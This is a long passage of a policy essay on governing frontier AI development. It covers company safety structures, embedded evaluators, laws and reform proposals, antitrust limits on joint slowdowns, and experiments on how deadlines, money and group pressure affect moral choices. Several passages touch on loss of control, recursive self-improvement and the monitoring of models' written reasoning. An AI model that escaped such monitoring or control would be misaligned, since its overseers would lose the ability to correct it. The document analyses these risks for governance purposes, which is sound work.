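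The staff need resources as well as honesty, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

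Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had a lot more to do, according to TIME. Soon afterwards, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people who said that Leike's team never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised, and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. These people may have been disappointed former colleagues, but Leike also said publicly that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

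The promise covered four years but set no public schedule, so the company could fall behind for months without clearly breaking it. Nobody outside management was responsible for checking how much computing power the team received. A stronger version would have set an amount for each quarter and required the board's approval for any cut. Executives could still have reduced the budget, but they would have had to do it openly. Denying the team computing power made its research more likely to fail, although providing it wouldn't have guaranteed success.

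### Who takes the risk of objecting

Interviews with ethics staff in Silicon Valley help explain why good motives often fail without formal authority. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) found that these "ethics owners", whose job was to handle their employers' ethical problems, had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers can be trusted to sort things out, that technology can solve most problems, and that ethics has to fit with what the market rewards. A checklist for engineers is compatible with all three beliefs, but a proposal to abandon a profitable product conflicts with each of them, however good the person proposing it is at her job.

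Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described responsible AI work that began only after bad publicity or a complaint. People often did it on top of their official jobs, and performance reviews gave them little credit because their organisations measured other things. In such a company, an engineer who spends a week investigating unfair results may fall behind a colleague who spends it on a new feature, even if nobody punishes her.

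*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023), based on 25 interviews, found a similar problem. It calls the employees it studied "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for new practices instead of applying established ones. Product launches came first, ethical improvements were hard to measure with the metrics managers used, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. As a result, anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk. The risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who could more easily get a reputation for being difficult.

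These are small studies of people willing to talk about their work, and they mostly concern harms such as bias and invasions of privacy. They don't show how often companies ignore objections, and safety researchers at frontier companies may have more influence because they are harder to replace. But the three studies closely agree that when a company claims to care about ethics without giving anyone the power to act, it gets credit for employing people to work on ethics while those employees bear the risk of doing their jobs.

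A rule can shift some of this risk. If a launch requires a tester's signature, she is doing her job when she refuses to sign, and a manager who wants to overrule her has to explain why. Without that rule, she has to interrupt other people's work and ask them for a favour. Legal protection for whistleblowers can help if she takes her concerns outside the company, but a signature requirement may resolve the matter before she needs to.

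### Evaluators inside the company

Boards and the public also depend on a company's own account of itself, a weakness that embedded evaluators address. Outside assessors typically get a nearly finished model for a short time and see what the company decides to share. An embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's, could follow a model from the planning of its training to its release. She could read the internal discussion of a failed test, see whether staff reran the test until the model passed, and compare the company's published risk report with what its engineers told one another.

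An outside evaluator doesn't need to compete for promotion with the people she is assessing. Outsiders expect her to report problems such as a rushed launch review, whereas an employee who reported one might harm her career at the company. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants legislation to require them.

Access gives evaluators no power to stop anything, so a lot depends on their contract. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can find a serious problem and have to keep quiet about it. A company that can end the arrangement at any time can remove an evaluator who asks awkward questions. Someone who works beside a friendly team for a year may also start to share its view of what counts as acceptable. Fixed terms, rotation and a right to publish findings with trade secrets removed would help.

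Embedded evaluators can't replace a company's directors, so they might be most useful working with people who can. Anthropic's trustees have that power but may not notice a technical danger that an evaluator would be well placed to see. An evaluator who reported directly to the trust could give it a reason to act before a launch. A company might resist this arrangement because it would lose some control over what its overseers hear, but that loss of control is also why the arrangement could work.

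### Where goodwill is still needed

The public benefit corporation is the structure that depends most on goodwill, because it permits directors to be cautious but hardly ever compels them to be. Safety frameworks and internal teams also depend on goodwill, at least while the executives they constrain can rewrite the policy or withhold the budget. They still help, because they make it more embarrassing to abandon caution and give people who argue for it some support. That could decide a close case if the executives are reasonably conscientious, but probably not if they are determined to launch.

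Anthropic's trust depends less on the chief executive's goodwill, since trustees who own no shares choose most of the directors who can dismiss him. It still depends on the trustees being willing to provoke a crisis, and on founders and employees accepting the result. Stein-Perlman warns that who really holds power in an AI company may differ from what the documents say, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. Nobody outside Anthropic will know how strong the trust is until the trustees oppose something that the founders badly want.

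The designs that work without management's goodwill are those that someone outside management can start and management cannot cancel. OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general come closest, because they include a power to halt a release and outsiders have a say in whether the terms stay in force. Members of the safety committee still have to decide to use that power. An evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish would also work even if the company were unwilling, but it could only expose a problem that someone else would then have to fix. No existing arrangement stops a dangerous release automatically, and one would be hard to build because someone has to judge what is dangerous.

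Such strong powers have drawbacks. A committee can halt a useful medical model by mistake, and a structure that protects founders from impatient investors does so even when the founders have poor judgment. DT Next reports that the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long objected to giving founders more votes than their financial stakes justify. The council usually worries about shareholders' losses, but founders' mistakes with frontier AI could also harm people who own no shares and have no vote.

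Developers' ethical motives may matter most when a company first writes its rules, before strict rules would require anyone to give up much. Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME, and Altman helped design the board that later dismissed him. By the time a company is preparing to sell shares, its leaders have much more to protect. In the months before its listing, Anthropic gave its founders new voting power and a way to help overrule one of the trust's appointments.

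## The case for rules that bind every company

Supporters of legislation want rules that cover every frontier developer and that, unlike a company's own safety policy, no developer can cancel.

### Sincere concern and self-interest

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and more outside supervision. Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

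The listing is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests, because someone who sincerely believes that Anthropic makes AI safer would also want it to be well funded. Still, outsiders can't tell whether ethical or commercial motives would prevail if the two conflicted, which is a good reason not to rely on developers' consciences.

Karpf also thinks monitoring fails without penalties. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and threatens huge fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn will eventually apply to join the company, but matching those salaries would make them depend on people with a stake in it. He fears a repeat of Arthur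 Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. A government levy on AI companies could pay evaluators well without letting the companies choose them, although some evaluators would still hope for a job there later.

Amodei accepts much of this. In June 2025 he argued that laws might be needed to keep companies disclosing their safety tests, because their incentive to disclose them could change as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In his November 2026 essay, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. He and Karpf therefore disagree more about how much influence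 AI companies should have over laws than about whether to have them.

Many developers want rules for a more practical reason: they would slow down if their rivals had to. In July 2026 the leading AI companies signed a statement admitting to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A law would make it easier for developers who sincerely want to slow down to do so. But it is also easy for developers to say they would slow down before anyone has proposed a law that would make them do it.

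### How a rule changes the choice

Suppose a company has revenue of $65 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic would have at its third-quarter rate. Its testers find a dangerous fault that would take six weeks to fix. The company takes in about $7.5 billion in six weeks (65 × 6/52), and its executives expect to lose a fifth of that if they wait, so the delay would cost about $1.5 billion.

Suppose a law fines a company 3% of annual turnover, or $1.95 billion, for releasing a model with such a fault. If the chance of a fine is one in two, the expected fine is about $1 billion, and releasing the faulty model still pays by roughly $500 million. It would stop paying only if the chance of a fine exceeded 77% (1.5 ÷ 1.95) or the fine exceeded about 4.6% of turnover.

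Even so, the fine makes good motives more effective. It cuts the cost of waiting from $1.5 billion to about $500 million, and some executives would give up the smaller sum but not the larger one.

A law that binds rivals can also make delay cheaper, because much of the lost revenue goes to competitors that release in the meantime. If competitors with faulty models have to wait too, the company might lose only a tenth of its revenue for the period, or $750 million. That is less than the expected fine, so a purely selfish company would wait.

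An authority with the power to block the release changes the result more reliably. If the company can't sell the model until it fixes the fault, it gains nothing by rushing the release and can reduce its losses only by fixing the fault sooner. But the authority has to learn about the fault and act before launch. If the company has already published the model's weights, the authority can't retrieve every copy.

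These figures are illustrative. They leave out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which would make waiting more attractive, and the value of staying ahead in later rounds, which would make waiting less attractive.

### What the law can do now

In December 2026, companies that sell frontier models in Europe and the United States face several kinds of rules, few of which can stop a release.

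| Instrument | What it asks of frontier developers | Force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Binding, with fines and power to restrict or recall a model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
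| Illinois law | Hire independent auditors | Audit duty not yet in effect |
| Liability | Take reasonable care | Courts can award damages after harm occurs |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Develop safety standards and accept outside checks | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act comes closest to the calculation above. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. But an actual fine could be much smaller than the maximum, and a recall would cover only the European market and would probably not stop an American company from using the model internally to build the next one.

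The American state laws depend mostly on disclosure. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that Illinois goes slightly further by requiring independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee such organizations. The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. In the example, California would have to impose 1,500 maximum fines to match the cost of a six-week delay. Disclosure can still help, because staff, reporters and courts can compare a company's conduct with its published framework.

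Liability could cost a company far more than these fines. A company with a 20% chance of owing $10 billion for a cyberattack faces an expected cost of $2 billion, enough to make the six-week delay worthwhile. Hyperdimensional's October 2025 proposal, *Be It Enacted*, recommended relying on existing liability law for the next few years, along with mandatory transparency and a three-year halt to certain state AI laws.

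Relying on liability is reasonable for ordinary harms but much less so for the worst ones. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and victims may struggle to prove that its carelessness caused an attack. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, with no immunity for companies that merely comply with the rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

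The US government has also shown that it can stop a model without a new AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It also gives companies a poor incentive, because they can't tell in advance what conduct will lead to a suspension.

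A milder executive order that President Trump signed that month asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House Accord that followed in September barely changes companies' incentives, because a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment.

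### What reformers proposed in late 2026

Several people have proposed stricter limits, which differ mainly in what would hold a company back and who would decide.

| Proposal | What would hold a company back | Who would decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Unacceptable test results, capability that outruns safety, and a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor | A government agency | The capability thresholds |
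| Pachocki's common limits | A limit on perplexity and other measures until monitoring improves | Developers, by agreement | The milestone for going further, and who would verify it |
| A self-regulatory body | Shared industry standards | The industry, possibly under a government agency | What legal authority would support it |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on advanced development | Congress | When Congress would agree on the rules that end the pause |

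Amodei's principles would apply only to frontier companies. The first would require them to assess risks and report serious incidents when they begin training a model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. The second would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and would let regulators block training, internal use or release. The third would require embedded evaluators.

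The fourth principle sets the 60- to 90-day wait. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no human involvement. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and companies could still use the model for safety work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI.

Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks a 90-day wait is too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, Common Dreams reports. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested about nine months in *How to pace the US frontier*. If a company finishes a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would still let each model spend a month helping to build the next. With a nine-month wait, the company would have to use models at least two generations behind its newest.

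The exemption for safety work may also be hard to police, since some research makes a model both safer and more capable. Lifland and colleagues would partly address this by requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and to publish nearly all of the resulting code and outputs. A company that secretly used this share to improve its products would have to give the improvements to its rivals.

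Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency block a model that passes a capability threshold if its safety has not improved to match. He gives no thresholds, so the rule's strength depends almost entirely on the agency.

That is a serious weakness if regulators are slow or ill-informed. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States has no public body with the technical and legal capacity that recent AI proposals assume, and they want Congress to create one. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further and argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because scientists don't know how to reliably determine what a model might do later. Dangerous development could then continue with government approval.

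Simpler rules would be easier for regulators to enforce. For example, Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers, which leaves less for building new models. An auditor can check this without knowing how dangerous a model is. But the rule slows harmless research as much as harmful research. Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a direct limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, although they admit that this is more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments. Even under that limit, a risk close to 1% every month would add up to about 11% a year.

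### A shared limit or an industry regulator

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026 would start with an agreement among developers. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects major new capabilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (lower means better predictions). He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor AI better, for instance with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

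The limit would be hard to apply fairly. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well. One divides it into 100 tokens with an average error of 0.7, and the other into 140 tokens with an average error of 0.5. Both have a total error of 70, but a limit of 0.6 per token would stop only the second model. Measuring the error per character would fix this, although differences in training data could still distort the comparison.

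Perplexity can also barely change while models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the improvement came from training after the pretraining stage. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that improvement. Pachocki mentions "other measurements", but according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, he didn't specify the safety milestone or who would check it.

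A standing industry body could settle such details. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested one in the summer of 2026, modelled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Altman and Musk praised it, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

An industry body might have technical knowledge that a government agency lacks, but its members would be judging their competitors and, in effect, themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Even with this support, the advocacy group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI industry body with no law behind it would probably be weaker still.

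### A ban, and the problem of foreign rivals

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Unlike a fine, an enforced ban would leave companies no profitable way to continue the prohibited work.

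Congress may be more receptive to the bill after Democrats take control in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But Trump could veto it, and he has called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Opponents of a ban worry that American companies would stop while Chinese ones carried on. This is one of Amodei's reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and colleagues reply that limits on American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This argument is persuasive for developers that rely on copying, but less so for any that can advance the frontier themselves. Export controls on chips, which Amodei supports, could help slow those developers. He also thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

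The China objection is therefore stronger against a long pause than against a 90-day wait. It is also weaker against rules on sales, since the EU can restrict a Chinese model in its market as easily as an American one. An indefinite pause would probably require some agreement with China.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei argued in September that AI companies should set standards together while lawmakers worked, because legislation takes time and AI is advancing fast, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But some agreements to slow down together are risky under competition law.

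The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, customers pay more for bread, so courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever the reason for it. For agreements that are part of a legitimate joint project, courts use a "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the legality of a joint slowdown would depend on which approach a court used. If the court saw the slowdown as only an agreement to restrict output, even a compelling safety reason would probably not make it legal.

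The firm thinks a promise to slow down collectively would look much worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. But the legally safer promise leaves out the part that would delay a release. An existing law that protects joint research gives companies only partial protection.

Lawyers disagree about whether a court would let AI companies agree to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies trapped themselves by talking about slowing down instead of developing safety procedures together. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Lawrence's view makes sense if the danger is real and the agreement does no more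 than necessary, but the companies would have to prove both.

Companies can also break competition law by agreeing to be less careful. European carmakers worked together on cleaner engines, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion. This suggests that AI companies should treat any shared safety standard as a minimum that each is free to exceed.

On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), much of the case rests on public statements that the companies' leaders made on 12 September. Public support for an idea is weak evidence of a binding agreement, so the case may well fail.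 While it is pending, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage more specific promises.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning it would protect them from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The concern is reasonable, because companies discussing a slowdown in private could also divide customers or exclude a newcomer. A waiver would be easier to defend if officials attended the discussions and published the results.

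Legislation avoids most of this problem. If Congress orders every frontier company to wait 90 days, each can obey without making an agreement with its rivals. The people suing the companies say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

### Where motives still matter

Even a strong law depends on what companies tell the authorities. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company also hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law covers, so it isn't proof of bad faith. But when a definition is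 unclear, a company can usually find a reading that lets it hide an incident, or it can report the incident anyway because it wants regulators to understand the danger.

Mowshowitz worries that any risk report can be gamed. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". There may be a more innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to promise less when breaking a promise is illegal. Either way, the legal document may omit information that the company's own safety staff consider important for regulators to see.

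Motives also matter in lobbying, because companies help write the rules that will bind them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei called in June 2026 for a government agency that could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground aircraft. The draft bill that Anthropic gave congressional offices that autumn was much weaker than that proposal.

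Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could halt a model independently. Companies could pay their own auditors, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

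"Imminent" may be the most damaging word in Anthropic's draft bill. If testers find that a model could help someone make a poison, the danger may be serious even if no one can show that an attack is about to happen. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

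Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI read the draft more charitably, at first calling it "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with much broader powers to make rules and order emergency shutdowns. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit those powers for fear that a president would abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the Trump administration had barred the company from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. But fear of abuse explains the draft's role for a judge much better than it explains overriding the states.

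*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company would clarify that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Amodei went further in his November essay, saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. He also promised to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities.

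Bullock praised Amodei's essay but no longer trusts Anthropic. He says the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported, and he predicts that it will keep opposing strong ones. He suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. The answer would be most informative on provisions that could make Anthropic lose its lead, such as a long wait before a new model helps build the next one.

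## Does good character hold under deadlines, money and group pressure?

Suppose a tester joined an AI company to help prevent disasters. Five days before a launch, she sees a few worrying results that nobody else has noticed. Writers who want to cultivate character think her response depends a lot on her habits. If she has practised reporting awkward findings, she will probably report these, while a colleague without that practice might not, even with the same deadline. People who think competition defeats good intentions expect the deadline to influence her decision more than her character does.

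Amodei's strategy implies that a careful recruit will find it easier to speak up among careful colleagues, but Zarkesh's letter suggests that working with them may also make it easier for her to believe a launch is right. Governance reformers predict that she will behave better if the launch needs her signature, while supporters of legislation would rather not rely on her character at all.

These predictions about individual developers would be hard to test on a real launch. The evidence comes mostly from students and online volunteers who faced much smaller temptations, and from developers' accounts of their own work.

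### Hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who had chosen a helping profession, to prepare a short talk and record it in the building next door. Some had to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a man beaten by robbers, and others about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

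Among the 40 students, 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 45% of those who went straight over and 10% of those who were late. Students who were about to discuss the Good Samaritan helped more often than the others (53% against 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Several students on their way to discuss the parable stepped over the man who needed help. Three measures of the students' type of religiosity didn't predict who would help.

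The percentages come from very small groups (5 of 8 students, 10 of 22, and 1 of 10), so one more helper would have doubled the last figure. The study is decent evidence that hurry matters, but it was too small to give a good estimate of how much, or to rule out a real benefit from thinking about the parable. It was also a weak test of virtue, because the questionnaires asked about the students' religious outlook, not whether they made a habit of helping people.

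Some students said afterwards that they had not recognised the scene as an ethical decision until they thought about it later. Others arrived anxious and had apparently decided not to stop because the experimenter was depending on them. A tester near a launch date can face the same conflict, since her colleagues and customers are waiting for her too.

Personality did seem to affect how people helped once they had stopped. Those who pressed help on the man even after he said he was fine tended to hold more orthodox beliefs. Darley and Batson suggest that the situation tends to control an instant decision, such as whether to stop, while personality can affect a slower one. This conclusion is tentative and rests on 16 helpers. If it is right, a tester's character should matter more in a week-long review than when a manager asks for objections in the last two minutes of a meeting.

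### Money

In 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mouse was surplus to research and would have died anyway, so anyone who refused the money saved its life. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in pairs over how to split €20, which they received only if they agreed to let a mouse die. Of the sellers, 72% accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%.

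Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower moral values, but not everybody gave way. According to a passage from their paper in *Markets Tempt*, 22.2% of the traders in pairs and 24.1% of those in the larger market never made a deal. When people chose alone from a list of prices, 27.1% refused even €50.

Breyer and Weimann objected in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014) that most customers accept or reject a fixed price, so the people who decided alone were the ones facing a typical market choice. This objection matters for economics but less for AI launches, because a release meeting is more like bargaining than shopping. They also pointed out that the share of mice killed hardly differed, at 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% when they decided in pairs.

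Their most damaging objection was that the two conditions differed in several ways. The bargainers shared the decision with someone else, and they played ten rounds, only one of which counted. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from that of the extra rounds. Students in Zurich could either take a share of 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share of students willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

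| | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

When the number of rounds was held constant, the market made no significant difference, and the increase came from repetition. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who behaved well in one round may have felt entitled to behave worse in another. Another possible reason is that each decision in the longer game had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. Bartling and colleagues claim that neither experiment shows that markets erode morals, but not that markets never do.

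The repetition result may matter more for developers than the original claim about markets. Someone who trains a model makes many small decisions before launch, and few of them seem likely to matter. She can be reliable on most days and still fail on an important one. If she has a 10% chance of letting a serious problem pass at each launch, and the launches are independent, she has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten launches (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

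In a separate group of 62 students, all but one expected most people to call it wrong to take 20 francs and forgo the donation. Yet in the one-round version without a market, 62% of those deciding were willing to forgo the donation for 20 francs or less. So teaching developers that rushed testing is wrong may achieve little, since most probably know it already.

### Competition

The result of a single experiment may depend on details of its design. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly chose 50 of the 95 designs they received, and 45 went ahead, with a total of 18,123 online participants.

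The experimental designs varied a lot. In one, people earned money for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, and some could also win a bonus by claiming more than a rival. In another, participants competed at a simple computer task and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Assuming normally distributed behaviour, a random person from the competitive condition would have behaved worse than a random person from the control about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. By the researchers' strict standard, four designs found a clear negative effect and one found a clear positive effect.

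The variation between designs was larger than the average effect. If both estimates are right, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten designs. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly did not, on their own, provide even suggestive evidence that competition worsens behaviour.

This result counts against a general claim that competition corrupts people, but in a race between AI companies, moral behaviour also affects who wins. Only 26 of the 45 designs included that link. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that it mattered, although they had limited statistical power to detect an effect. The experiments also tested only whether competition changes people, not whether careful companies fall behind.

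### Groups

Many people usually share responsibility for a launch, so any one of them can think that her objection won't matter. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied this reasoning in groups of eight, where each person chose between receiving money and saving the lives of eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person chose the money. More people chose the money than when each decided alone about one mouse.

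A rough calculation shows why refusing felt pointless. Suppose each of the other seven people has a 46% chance of taking the money, as in the earlier experiment. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%, so your refusal saves the mice only about one time in 75. In an earlier working paper, Falk and Szech found that people's beliefs about whether their choice would matter were a main cause of the effect, and that the effect grew when they repeated the experiment.

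This is the replaceability argument on a small scale. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Falk describes the same reasoning in markets with many traders.

The experiment's rule gave people unusually little reason to refuse, because one selfish person could undo seven refusals. If a launch needs eight signatures, one refusal is enough to stop it. A developer who would give up under the experiment's rule might therefore object when every signature is required, as governance reformers predict.

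### People, issues and organisations

In 2010, Kish-Gephart and colleagues pooled about three decades of research on unethical choices at work and found that people's characteristics, the moral issue itself and the organisation all mattered. People with more developed moral reasoning made fewer unethical choices, as did people in organisations with a strong ethical culture. Having a code of conduct made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for other features of the organisation, but enforcing one did.

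Much of this research relied on questionnaires and hypothetical cases, so it is better evidence of correlation than of causation. It still suggests that character influences decisions but doesn't determine them alone. A company that hires conscientious people should get somewhat better decisions from them, but it will lose part of this advantage if managers ignore their own rules.

People take a moral problem more seriously when harm is likely, severe, and close to them. Frontier AI could cause harm that is severe but uncertain and distant, as when a model might one day help one stranger attack another. A developer may worry more about a colleague who has to work all weekend because of a delay.

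### Two ways a release meeting can go wrong

Psychologists call it ethical fading when people stop noticing the moral side of a decision and see it as a technical or business one. Suppose testers tried 400 times to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and it complied 6 times. At the release meeting, a slide lists "1.5% failure rate" between the model's speed and its running costs. An engineer says the last model's rate was 2%. Somebody asks whether a fix would make the model refuse too many harmless requests, and the group spends 20 minutes on that. The discussion is competent, but nobody mentions the people whose systems an attacker could break into.

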